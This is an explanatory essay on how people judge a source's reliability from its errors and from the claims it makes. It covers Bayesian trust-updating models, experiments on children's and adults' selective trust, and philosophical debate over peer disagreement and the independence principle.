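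An error of method can still be the easier kind to allow for, once someone understands it. Allchin points out that indirect methods of observation typically fail in predictable ways. Microscope users know that certain lenses distort images and can correct for the distortion. Electron microscopists once saw a structure in bacteria called the mesosome and later traced it to the way they had prepared their samples. That gave them reason to distrust pictures of mesosomes, but not to give up electron microscopes. Similarly, a friend who always underestimates journey times is still useful to someone who knows to add half an hour.

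Someone who draws a mistaken conclusion about a subject may still report evidence on it accurately. For example, a doctor who still believes a refuted theory of a disease may correctly count how many of her patients recovered.

Success in one area can suggest reliability in another for the same reasons. Nguyen imagines someone who generally trusts their own moral judgment but knows that they tend to misjudge what is racially insensitive. When their friend Jed, whose moral judgment they have found to be good on other matters, tells them that a Halloween costume is insensitive, they take his word for it, although they cannot see the problem. This is sensible if both kinds of judgment depend on the same perceptiveness. Huang gives a similar example from finance: a record of predicting the energy market may indicate skill at predicting the market for renewable energy. The inference becomes riskier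 as the subjects become less alike.

Some errors go together without showing anything about a person's general ability. Weatherall and O'Connor note that Americans who dismiss climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership poses relatively few risks. Some researchers explain such clusters by an underlying worldview or personality, while Weatherall and O'Connor argue that they can also arise just because people trust those who share their beliefs. On either explanation, someone who is sure that both views are mistaken can use one to predict the other. But this works only because the views belong to the same cluster, so neither error is a reason to doubt the person's account of a traffic accident or their skill as a plumber.

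### How young children respond to errors

People start judging others' reliability by their known errors early in life. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment, in which a child watches two people name familiar objects. One is consistently right and the other consistently wrong, calling a ball a shoe, for example. The two then give conflicting information about something new, and preschool children tend to believe the person who was right before.

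In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005), the psychologists Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris tested whether three- and four-year-olds trust accurate speakers over inaccurate or ignorant ones. Four-year-olds could predict which speaker would be wrong, and they preferred to ask and believe the accurate one. Three-year-olds did not, but both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing them. In a further experiment, the children's preference applied to how new objects are used as well as what they are called.

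Kathleen Corriveau and Harris found in 2009 that three- and four-year-olds still favored the more accurate person a week later. Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. In experiments that Koenig and Vikram Jaswal published in 2011, preschoolers who had heard someone misname dogs preferred to learn from another person about manufactured objects as well as dogs. Children preferred a dog expert's names for dogs but had no preference for the expert when learning about manufactured objects. This difference may be sensible, because an adult who gets the names of common animals wrong probably has some general difficulty with words, whereas knowing many breeds of dog takes special study that does not help with tools.

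Children also take the cause of an error into account. Erika Nurmsoo and Elizabeth Robinson (2009) had children aged three to five work out the identity of a hidden toy with the help of a puppet. If the puppet had been wrong earlier despite having full information, the children tended to ignore it and guess for themselves. They were more willing to believe a well-informed puppet if its earlier mistakes had come from a lack of information. In effect, they distinguished a persistent fault from a mistake that anyone in the same position might have made.

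A speaker's confidence competes with their past accuracy when children decide whom to believe. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested 96 four- and five-year-olds, who preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one when the two differed in nothing else. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, older children were more likely than younger ones to side with the hesitant speaker.

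These experiments closely match the strongest case for trust by agreement. The children already know what a ball is, so they have good grounds for calling the speaker's statement an error, and the new question is usually of the same kind as the old ones. The evidence is also very strong, since on the figures used earlier, three errors in three plain statements would lower the probability that a source is careful from 0.5 to 0.002. The experiments show that children notice such a record, but not that they would give the right weight to one error among several correct statements. Children also favor informants who are older, stronger, more familiar or nicer, so reliability is only part of what they respond to. Adults may trust people less for disagreeing with them about politics, even when judging those people's skill at something unrelated.

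### When the listener is the one who is wrong

The listener decides what counts as a known error, and may be certain of something false. Suppose a source says something true that the listener is certain is false. The listener lowers the probability that the source is careful from 0.5 to 0.11, whereas someone who knew the truth would have raised it to 0.61. If this happens three times, the listener's probability falls to 0.002, while their probability that a second source is careful rises to 0.80 if that source shares all three of the listener's mistakes. The listener's arithmetic is correct, but they end up almost certain that the better source is careless.

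Comparing beliefs is only as reliable as the beliefs the listener starts with. The table shows how often a listener will agree with each of three sources on questions with two possible answers, if everyone's mistakes are independent.

| How often the listener is right | Agreement with a source who is right 90% of the time | With one who is right 50% of the time | With one who is right 30% of the time |
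|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 50% | 34% |
| 70% | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 50% | 58% |

A listener who is usually right will rank sources correctly by comparing their beliefs with his own. One who does no better than chance learns nothing from the comparison, and one who is right 30% of the time ranks the sources in exactly the wrong order. Few people are wrong that often on ordinary matters, but someone who learned about vaccines from a quack could easily be on that subject. People's mistakes are also often not independent. Two people who rely on the same quack will agree on his errors, and each will take this as a sign that the other is well informed.

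Nguyen thinks the danger is greatest in fields where only an expert can recognize another expert, and where no visible result or neighboring field provides a check. He calls such fields cognitive islands and suggests morality and art as likely examples. A person with fairly good moral judgment can pick good advisers and improve, while a racist will pick other racists, whose advice will make the racist's views worse. Nguyen calls this outcome a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or malice. In other fields, results can expose the error, as when someone with absurd ideas about engines chooses a mechanic who shares them and the car still doesn't start.

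People in this position might not do better if they stopped judging sources. Nguyen describes simulations by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner in which agents let everybody influence them, without filtering for reliability. This promoted true beliefs only when the more confident agents were more often correct. Otherwise, it promoted whichever beliefs were already deeply entrenched.

A listener can do better by asking how they would have found out if they were the one in error. Many independent records give the date the Second World War ended, so a person who had it wrong would soon come across the right one. Allchin regards this kind of agreement between independent sources as the main protection against the failure of any one of them. Many beliefs that feel just as certain lack this protection, because the listener learned them from the people who also taught the listener whom to distrust.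 Nguyen suggests that economics might be like this. Libertarian economists would then treat agreement from other libertarians as confirmation and dismiss Marxists as hopelessly mistaken, and Marxists would do the same in reverse. Neither group could discover that it was wrong by counting the other's mistakes.

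## Judging a source by the claim in dispute

Suppose a neighbor you have never spoken to tells you that the council plans to close the local school. You think this is unlikely because the council enlarged the school last year, but you will not find out for months. Under expectation-based updating, you should then think the closure is somewhat more likely and the neighbor somewhat less reliable.

A known error is the extreme case of an unlikely claim, one that the listener is practically certain is false. The method also covers many less extreme cases, because it needs only a credence in the claim and a first guess at the speaker's reliability. Collins and Hahn (2019), in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, point out that it can therefore handle a single event, such as one witness's account in court, for which the listener has no past outcomes to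 check. Some philosophers object that it begs the question to hold a claim against the person who makes it while the claim is still in dispute. Even if they are wrong, the method might make listeners less accurate, and testing this requires an exact statement of the method.

How far you should believe the neighbor depends on how reliable they are, but your only evidence of their reliability is how likely the closure seems. Philosophers have two main models for judging the neighbor's reliability and the likelihood of the closure at the same time.

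### A source that either knows or guesses

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared ways of confirming a hypothesis with instruments that may not work properly. Their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) treats witnesses in the same way. Their model has only two kinds of source. A reliable source says "true" exactly when the claim is true. An unreliable source is a randomizer, whose reports are unrelated to whether the claim is true. The listener does not know which kind the source is.

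The model takes three inputs. Suppose your credence in the closure is 0.1, your trust in the neighbor (your credence that they are reliable) is 0.5, and a randomizer would say "true" with probability 0.5. If the council does plan to close the school, a reliable neighbor will say so and a randomizer will say so half the time, so the probability of the report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it doesn't, only a randomizer would report a closure, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises your odds from 1/9 to 1/3 and your credence from 0.1 to 0.25.

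The same figures give the new trust. The overall probability of hearing the report was 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30. Of this, only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 comes from the case in which the neighbor is reliable and the closure is real. Your trust is now 0.05/0.30, so it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17. With h for the credence, r for the trust and a for the probability that a randomizer says "true", the general formulas are:

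new credence = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

new trust = hr / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

You expect a reliable source to say "true" with probability h and a randomizer to say it with probability a, so your trust in the source should fall whenever h is smaller than a. The change in trust therefore depends on how surprising the claim is compared with how readily an unreliable person would make it. If the neighbor spreads nearly every rumor, so that a is 0.9, your trust should fall slightly even if you thought the closure was 80% likely.

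The randomizer represents a listener's ignorance, not how unreliable people decide what to say. A listener who knows nothing about why an unreliable stranger says what they say has no reason to expect the stranger's reports to lean toward the truth or away from it.

A speaker can recover from a surprising claim if other people make it too. Suppose four strangers, each with an initial trust of 0.5, independently tell you about the closure:

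| Strangers who have reported the closure | Credence in the closure | Trust in each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

After the fourth report you trust the first stranger more than you did before they spoke, although they have said nothing further. This U-shaped path is a distinctive prediction of the model, and psychologists have tested it. It also shows that trust in a speaker can depend heavily on who else speaks, since someone who alone notices something unlikely and true will look like a guesser until another witness reports it too.

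### A source that may be wrong more often than right

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst a source can be is uninformative. The model Olsson developed with Staffan Angere also allows for anti-reliable sources. The listener spreads their trust over every reliability from 0 to 1, where a source at 1 is always right, a source at 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a source at 0 is always wrong.

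Simulations usually start the listener with a distribution called beta(2,1), under which the weight on each reliability is proportional to the reliability itself. A reliability of 1 gets twice the weight of 0.5, and a reliability of 0 gets none. The mean is 2/3, so the listener expects the source to be right about two times in three. With m for this mean, von Sydow and colleagues write Olsson's rule for the credence as:

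new credence = mh / [mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

This is Bayes' rule with the listener's average trust in place of a known reliability. For the closure, mh is 0.067 and (1 − m)(1 − h) is 0.30, so your credence rises from 0.1 to 0.067/0.367, or 0.18.

The report also changes the weight on each possible reliability x:

new weight = old weight × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the probability that a source with reliability x would say "true". If you think the closure is only 10% likely, a perfect source had a 0.1 chance of reporting it, one that guesses at random 0.5, and one that is always wrong 0.9. The report therefore shifts weight from high reliabilities to low ones, and the mean reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.55. If your credence had been 0.5, every source would have been equally likely to make the report, and your trust would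 not have changed.

If you allow for anti-reliable sources, repeated reports of the closure from the same neighbor can eventually lower your credence in it. Suppose the neighbor has fresh evidence each time, and you apply the two formulas after every report. The second report takes your credence to 0.21 and your mean trust to 0.47. You now think the neighbor is wrong more often than right, so the third report lowers your credence to 0.19. After the fifth it is 0.08, lower than before the neighbor said anything. This is anti-updating, in which your credence moves away from what the reports support. If the neighbor was well informed all along, you have treated accurate reports as evidence against a true claim.

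### How accurate the method is

Hahn and colleagues tested Olsson's rule on a simulated listener who hears ten reports from one source about one claim. They varied both the source's true reliability and the base rate (how often claims of that kind are true) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. They measured the squared distance between the listener's final credence and the truth. They compared this listener with one whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66, about where the first listener's trust began, and with an optimal listener who knew the source's reliability exactly.

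When the listeners began with a credence of 0.5, the one who revised their trust in the source did about as well as the one who did not, and slightly worse when the source was good. In later simulations, the same researchers tested the Bovens–Hartmann rule the same way and got almost identical results. A rule that seems plainly reasonable thus gave listeners almost no advantage over keeping a fixed, moderate level of trust.

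None of these listeners could recognize a systematic liar. Suppose the claim is true and the source says "false" every time. A listener who starts with a credence of 0.5 and a mean trust of 0.67 partly believes the first report, so the next one agrees with what they already think and raises their trust in the source. After three reports, the listener's credence in the claim is 0.10 and their trust in the liar has risen to 0.75. Starting with less trust doesn't help, because a listener with a mean trust of exactly 0.5 learns nothing from any report, and one who starts lower will disbelieve honest people.

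Listeners learned more about their sources when they knew the base rate and used it as their initial credence. Someone who knows that 95% of such claims are false has reason to doubt a source that calls nearly all of them true. At extreme base rates, the Olsson listener came close to trusting sources as much as their actual reliability warranted, and did better than the fixed-trust listener with sources that were wrong more often than right.

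The gain in accuracy was still limited. Errors stayed large for many anti-reliable sources, and revising trust reduced accuracy when a good source reported on claims with an extreme base rate. The listener then had such strong expectations that they practically ignored the reports, as you did with the well-informed neighbor. The method is worst at letting a good source correct people when they think a claim is very unlikely, which is also when they are most tempted to discount the speaker.

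People rarely listen to just one source. Von Sydow and colleagues studied how the method works over time in a network of 50 simulated agents. Each agent occasionally received evidence for or against a true claim, and could tell its neighbors its opinion once its credence was high enough. Some agents revised their trust in their sources and others kept it fixed. The researchers also simulated copies of the agents that received the same evidence but never talked to each other.

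When the evidence was right 66% of the time, the agents who talked and revised their trust were clearly closest to the truth after about 20 rounds. By the end of the 50 rounds, the agents who talked but kept their trust fixed had overtaken them. The average for the agents who revised their trust stopped rising because some of their networks had settled into opposed camps, whose members took reports from the other side as evidence for their own view. When the evidence was right 80% or 90% of the time, the agents who revised their trust got to the truth sooner and lost little or nothing later.

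Von Sydow and colleagues suggest that speed can be useful, for example when the claim is that there is a tiger in the forest. They also report that they could not agree on how to interpret the results. One reason for caution is that the method makes people sure quickly, whether or not they are right. When the evidence was wrong two times in three, the results were a mirror image, and the same agents were the quickest to become convinced of the falsehood.

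### One report at a time or all together

The well-informed neighbor lost your confidence because you dealt with the reports one at a time, carrying forward only your latest credence in the closure and your latest trust in the neighbor. The closure and the neighbor's reliability were independent before the neighbor spoke, but the first report linked them, so the neighbor is now probably reliable if the closure is real and probably unreliable if it isn't. In the Bovens–Hartmann example, your trust of 0.17 after the first report is a weighted average of 0.67 if the closure is real and 0 if it isn't. If you remember only the 0.17, you will give the wrong weight to whatever the neighbor says next.

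Bayes' rule applied to all the reports together keeps the link. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) contains the exact formula for a listener who starts with a beta distribution, and the result depends only on how many of the source's reports say "true" and how many say "false". For beta(2,1) it simplifies to:

likelihood ratio = (number of "true" reports + 1) / (number of "false" reports + 1)

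The formula counts a copied report only once. The next table compares the two ways of responding to a source who always says "true", each time on fresh evidence, when the initial credence is 0.1.

| "True" reports so far | Credence, updating one at a time | Credence, updating on all together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 10 | under 0.01 | 0.55 |

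Updating on one report at a time also makes the order of the reports matter. Suppose a listener with an initial credence of 0.5 hears "true" three times and then "false" three times from one source. The early reports raise both the listener's credence and their trust in the source, so the later reports look like mistakes, and the listener finishes at 0.56. If the same six reports come in the opposite order, the listener finishes at 0.44. Updating on all six at once gives 0.5. It is hard to defend a rule under which two people with identical evidence disagree only because they heard it in a different order.

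The obvious remedy is for the listener to recalculate after each report, using everything the source has said so far. The researchers who ran the simulations think this is unrealistic, although in the simplest case a listener would only have to keep two tallies. Their deeper objection is that the final credence would then depend only on the initial trust and the full set of reports, so the listener's revised trust would have no influence of its own on what they believe. The listener would never really learn whom to trust, and their first guess about the source's reliability would always matter.

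Suppose a source says "true" 700 times and "false" 300 times about one claim. Either the claim is true and the source is right 70% of the time, or the claim is false and the source is right 30% of the time. Both explanations fit the reports equally well. Only the listener's initial trust favors the first, by 7 to 3 under beta(2,1). The formula therefore gives a credence of 0.70, which would stay the same after a million more reports in the same proportions. A listener who began with the opposite prior, beta(1,2), would end at 0.30. People who share enough evidence ordinarily come to agree whatever they thought at first, but these two listeners never will, because a single source's reports on one claim cannot establish whether the source is reliable.

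In the Bovens–Hartmann model, repeated reports from one source can change the listener's trust even more abruptly. Reliable sources in this model are never wrong, so a source that says "true" nine times and "false" once cannot be reliable. The listener's trust drops to 0, and their credence returns to where it was before the first report.

So a listener can update on one report at a time and get answers that depend on the order, or update on all of them together and never use what they have learned about the source. The dilemma is less severe when the source's reports are about different things. Suppose the neighbor reports the closure and then tells you something unrelated, which you think as likely as not. Your trust in the neighbor has fallen to 0.55, so you should believe the new claim to degree 0.55, rather than the 0.67 you would have given it if the neighbor had not mentioned the school.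 What a listener learns about a source from one question can properly affect what they believe on the next, provided that the questions are unrelated and the same habits make the source reliable on both. The method fails when the listener uses a source's reports on a question to decide how much to believe its further reports on the same question.

### What people do

Collins and colleagues found that people revise their judgments of a claim and its source together. In their experiments, 99 people, mostly recruited through a Swedish university, rated how convincing claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after hearing who had made them. The claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, for example, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. Another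 131 people rated the speakers' reliability instead. An expected claim, such as that people with a cough should drink plenty, raised the speaker's rating by about half a point, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.1.

Three of the four results replicated with people recruited online, 79 for each half. Reliable sources raised the ratings of claims by 2.2 points, unreliable sources lowered them by 1.7, and expected claims again increased trust in the speaker. Unexpected claims lowered trust by only 0.2 points on average, too little to distinguish from no effect.

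Collins and colleagues take the drop in belief after unreliable sources as support for Olsson's model, since a source that answers at random should leave a belief unchanged. The evidence is suggestive, but a drug addict who recommends valium has an obvious motive, and participants might have reacted to that motive without thinking that the speaker is usually wrong.

A further experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read that someone had made an expected or an unexpected claim and had later made another, on which most people would have no opinion, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found the later claim 0.64 points more convincing if the earlier one had been expected. The dilemma does not rule out this use of the method, because what people learn about a source from one question carries over to another. The researchers could not establish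 whether the expected claim had made the speaker more convincing or the unexpected one had made the speaker less so, because neither group differed clearly from people who read only the later claim.

Collins and Hahn ran six experiments on whether speakers who make unlikely claims lose less trust if they hedge with phrases such as "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think". In the fifth, 203 people read about 20 speakers, including Jake, who says that his sister Susie, known for being easily distracted, does her homework best in front of the television. People who saw only a description of the speakers rated their reliability at 74 out of 100 on average. The average was 51 when the speakers made their unlikely claims outright and 49 when they hedged with either phrase.

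In the last experiment, 204 people also learned that the claims had turned out to be wrong. The ratings then fell from 77 to 25 for outright claims, 22 for "I suspect" and 30 for "I might be wrong, but I think". This is at most weak evidence that the longer hedge helps. The result is discouraging for honest speakers, since admitting uncertainty gives listeners useful information about how much weight to give a claim.

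Across the two experiments, a claim that was merely unlikely lowered trust in the speaker by about 24 points, while a claim shown to be false lowered it by about 52. This pattern is not unreasonable. In the earlier example of a source who may be careful or careless, one certain error lowers the probability that the source is careful from 0.5 to 0.11. If the listener thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true, that probability falls only to 0.25, or about two thirds as far. The participants do not seem to have confused unlikely claims with known errors, though their trust fell a long way when they only expected the claim to be false.

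Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch looked for the U-shaped path among 100 people in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (2018) and among two more groups of 100 in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (2020). Participants read that the British stock market had historically had a 5% chance of crashing in any six-month period. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were completely certain it would crash within the next six months. In all three groups, trust in the first economist fell after that economist's forecast and rose again as the others agreed. By the end, participants in the 2020 experiments rated the first economist about as reliable as the other two, so they had revised their opinion even though that economist had said nothing more.

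Participants also noticed when the economists' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. In the later of the 2020 experiments, some participants learned that all three economists had studied at the same school, without learning whether it was a good one. They became less confident that there would be a crash, and they trusted the economists less. Participants who learned that the economists had gone to different schools did not change their minds. These results are in the direction the model predicts, but the researchers did not test whether people changed their minds by the right amount.

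In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) gave 465 people the case of a warehouse fire that was as likely to be arson as an accident. One investigator, Eric, reported arson. Participants then considered two of his colleagues, one who had read Eric's report before writing his own and one who had not. Most said they would rather consult the colleague who had not read it, unless both colleagues worked for different companies from Eric and used different evidence. Yet the report written without reading Eric's changed their credence in arson no more than the other report did, so the study does not show that people can escape the effects of order.

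Participants came to see colleagues who agreed with Eric as more reliable and those who contradicted him as less reliable. When two equally qualified investigators disagree about a question that was evenly balanced beforehand, the correct calculation lowers trust in both equally, from 0.67 to 0.63 in Olsson's model. A listener who takes the reports one at a time already leans toward Eric's view when the next investigator speaks, and so blames that investigator for the whole disagreement. Participants lost the most trust in the colleague who contradicted Eric without having seen his report, although that colleague was the better check on whether Eric was right.

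## Whether a disputed belief may count against the person who holds it

Suppose you and a colleague have read the same traffic studies for a planned bypass. You conclude that it will ease congestion in your town, and your colleague concludes that it won't. You could reason that because the bypass will ease congestion, your colleague is wrong and must be a poor judge of traffic studies, so their opinion gives you no reason to doubt your conclusion. This begs the question, because it assumes the claim you want to defend, and your colleague could dismiss you in the same way.

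Expectation-based updating is less blatant, because a listener who hears an unlikely claim trusts the speaker less but also finds the claim somewhat more likely than before. It still lets the listener's opinion on a disputed question count against anyone who disagrees, and philosophers are divided about whether it should.

### Ten disputed races

Two friends watch horse races with close finishes, and each says which of two horses won. At first they think they are equally good at this. They disagree about ten races, and nobody tells them the results. One of them then marks all ten races by his own verdicts, gives himself ten out of ten, and concludes that he is the better judge. Either friend would score ten by this method, whether he had been right about all the races or none of them. The score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about who is better.

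Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), shows that a more modest version of this reasoning fails too. Suppose that whenever the friends disagree, the first should be only 70% confident that he is right. If the races are independent, then after ten disagreements he should be 85% confident that he was right more often than his friend, and after a hundred he should be over 99.99% confident. Elga thinks it absurd that he could learn this just by comparing verdicts, even if he really is the better judge. The same problem arises for any figure above 50%, given enough races. He should therefore think that his friend is as likely to be right as he is. Elga calls this the equal weight view.

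Philosophers call the mistake bootstrapping. In the standard example, someone tests their own color vision by looking at a wall that seems red, concluding that it is red, and counting this as a time their color vision was right. After doing this with enough walls, they decide that their color vision is excellent.

Equal weight applies only to people who began by thinking that they were equally good judges of the question. Elga's general rule is that, when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match the probability you would have given before you thought the question through and heard their answer, taking into account the circumstances of the disagreement. If you already expected your friend to be the one who was wrong in 80% of your disagreements in very hot weather, you can be 80% confident that you are right when you disagree on a very hot day. Under this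 rule, you can discount other people's opinions heavily, provided that your reasons come from outside the dispute.

### The independence principle

David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, turns this restriction into a principle he calls Independence. When I assess the credentials of another person's belief about some claim to decide how far, if at all, to revise my own, I should do so "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind ...".

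Christensen wants to rule out reasoning that because a claim is true, anyone who denies it is wrong about it and can be ignored, however reliable they usually are. If that reasoning were acceptable, someone with no training could dismiss any number of experts.

Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends agree to split the bill, add a 20% tip and round up to the nearest dollar. They have often done this in their heads, their records are equally good, and neither seems tired or drunk. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. If the bill was $71.20, $43 is correct, since each share comes to $42.72 before rounding. Even so, most of his opponents agree that the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and think $45 about as likely.

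The principle covers the reasoning as well as the belief. Otherwise the first friend could say, "Our shares before rounding are $42.72, so $45 can't be right." This argument leaves out the $43 but begs the question just as badly. The first friend can still use facts about how they reasoned, such as having drunk less wine or used a calculator.

It is not always clear how much a person has to set aside. Christensen suggests that it may be only the disputed steps. If the second friend accepted the figure of $42.72 but still insisted on $45, the first could rely on the $42.72. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean either a particular piece of reasoning or a type of reasoning. If it means the particular piece, the first friend could do the sum again and rely on the second attempt.

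### Whether the original evidence still counts

Suppose two people have the same evidence, and it supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One has a credence of 0.2, and the other, who misread the evidence, has 0.8. If they split the difference, as the equal weight view recommends, they both end at 0.5. Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this treats the evidence as though it stopped mattering once they formed opinions about it. In Kelly's other example, which is worse for the view, two people should have a credence of 0.3, but they misread the evidence and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They settle on 0.8, and on the equal weight view this result seems to be reasonable.

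Kelly holds instead that people should respond to their total evidence, which includes the original evidence and other people's opinions about it. The person who read the evidence correctly should usually revise their belief less than the one who misread it.

This gives Kelly an answer to the bootstrapping argument. Kelly agrees that nobody should adopt a general policy of favoring their own verdicts. But if, in case after case, you saw what the evidence supported and your friend did not, you can reasonably conclude that you are the better judge. Kelly concedes that recognizing a weak argument can feel just like being too dogmatic to appreciate a good one. The view may therefore correctly describe which of two people is being reasonable, but it gives them little help in finding out, since each will think it favors them.

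Christensen answers that Independence concerns only how to respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's disagreement. Someone who responds to it correctly after misreading everything else still has an unreasonable belief. His stronger argument starts from the figures on the restaurant bill, which make it certain that each share is $43. If the friend gave this calculation its full weight, his confidence could not be lowered by a crowd of friends who disagreed, or by knowing that people often make mistakes in mental arithmetic. Almost everyone agrees that both should lower it, so the friend must put at least part of the calculation aside when he asks whether he has made a mistake.

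Similarly, someone who may have taken a drug that imperceptibly distorts algebraic reasoning cannot rule out its effects by observing that their algebra looks correct. This argument is hard to reject, but it shows only that people must sometimes set aside part of their reasoning, which is less than Independence requires.

### When the other person's answer is absurd

Now suppose the dinner was modest, and you calculate a share of $28 while your friend says $280. You will be sure your friend is wrong, apparently because of your own answer. Elga thinks his rule allows for this, because before the bill came you would have said that if you ever found your friend's answer insane, your friend was probably the one who had made the mistake. But if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such cases in the past, you should think you are both equally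 likely to be right.

Christensen discusses a case in which two friends have each checked their sums repeatedly with pencil, paper and calculator, and one still gets $43 and the other $45. Most people feel that the first friend can now stay confident. Christensen's explanation is that the first friend can rule out strange problems, such as joking or hallucinating, in himself but not in the other. Suppose each friend makes a slip in one of every twenty sums done mentally, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the other has such a problem. If they disagree after doing the sum mentally, the first friend should be about 50.5% confident that the fault lies with the other. If careful checking cuts each friend's chance of a slip to one in 100,000, he should be 99% confident. The first friend could work out these figures before seeing the bill, without using his answer of $43.

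Similar reasoning applies to a stranger who repeatedly disagrees with you about unrelated things. Christensen compares this to owning an almanac that you have good reason to think is 98% accurate. Of the almanacs other people own, 99% are just as good, and 1% are nearly always wrong because the publisher did no research. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one yes-or-no question, your credence in your almanac's answer should fall from 0.98 to 0.60. If the two then disagree on a second question, your credence in your almanac's first answer should rise to 0.93, and after a third disagreement to over 0.99. Two good almanacs would hardly ever contradict each other three times in a row, so the stranger's is almost certainly a bad one.

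This is not bootstrapping, because you had a reason to trust your almanac before you compared it with the stranger's, whereas the friend who marked the races by his own verdicts had no such reason. Christensen thinks people can similarly be more confident that they are not deranged than that a stranger isn't. But deranged people are presumably just as confident that they are not, so this confidence is a less secure starting point than a publisher's reliability.

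### Counterexamples to the principle

Errol Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that these explanations miss the point. Suppose you share an apartment with a roommate, and mail keeps arriving for a former tenant named Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes Adams still lives there. It seems sensible to think, "I know who lives in my apartment, and Adams doesn't, so Priscilla is wrong." Independence rules this out, because your knowledge of who lives there is the reasoning behind your belief.

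A defender could say that you can discount Priscilla's belief because you have more evidence than she does. Lord finds it bizarre that you may cite the fact that you have more evidence but not the evidence itself. Still, the defender's explanation makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. Priscilla sees only the envelopes, which would keep coming whether Adams had stayed or had left without telling the post office. Her belief therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and you can work this out without assuming that she is wrong. But Lord is right that nobody needs to work it out to be sure who lives in their own apartment.

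Lord then tries narrower versions of the principle. One applies only to people who share the same evidence. But when a professor and a student have read the same passage and disagree about what it argues, the professor can surely point to the sentence that settles it. The narrowest version applies only to peers, who have the same evidence and think each other equally likely to be right. Lord imagines that your roommate, who has seen everything you have and is normally as sensible as you are, thinks Adams lives in the apartment. Lord thinks the evidence alone entitles you to dismiss this opinion, even if you find that your roommate is sober and in his right mind.

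Lord admits that a defender of the principle will disagree about the roommate, so the narrowest version has no uncontroversial counterexample. But that version cannot explain why it is wrong for the student to say that the professor must be mistaken because the student thinks otherwise, which is the kind of dogmatism Christensen set out to explain. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples and endorses a revised principle that avoids them.

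The clearest counterexamples involve someone who has better evidence than the other person or is better placed to interpret it. When two researchers have read the same inconclusive studies, neither has that advantage, though each may believe they do.

### Ann and Beth

People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many other things. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who have discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may sometimes withhold treatment from dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is thoughtful and well informed but wrong about most of these questions. Ann can therefore expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too, even if she sets aside all her own reasoning about it. She doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to split the difference.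 Beth can discount Ann in the same way.

Elga welcomes this result, because critics had complained that the equal weight view would make people suspend judgment about almost everything controversial. He accepts that, in practice, people will defer most to advisers who agree with them on closely related questions. So people who follow a rule against favoring their own verdicts on the disputed question still end up trusting others according to agreement. Elga answers the charge that this lets people ignore opposing views by saying that they should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. They also seldom agree with their own side about everything, so he thinks the rule requires them to give way more often than they do.

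The rule can even require anti-updating, or moving away from the other person's view. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.8 that abortion is permissible, and expects Beth to be right about such questions 30% of the time. Learning that Beth thinks it impermissible multiplies Ann's odds by 0.7/0.3, which raises her credence to 0.90. If Beth starts at 0.2 and thinks the same of Ann, her credence falls to 0.10. They end up further apart after learning only that they disagree.

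An obvious objection is that Ann's views on souls and infants are in dispute too, so she should treat the whole cluster as one large question and set aside her reasoning about all of it. Elga replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is, since Ann's ethical outlook shapes even her view of which abilities make someone good at ethics. Similarly, you can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you set aside what the tabloids report, but not if you set aside the existence of the Earth. He therefore thinks the equal weight view gives no verdict on the larger dispute.

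Christensen is not sure that so little would be left. Ann would still know that Beth is human, intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He also thinks the pressure to compromise should weaken gradually as a disagreement widens, whereas Elga's account makes it hard to see how the change could be gradual.

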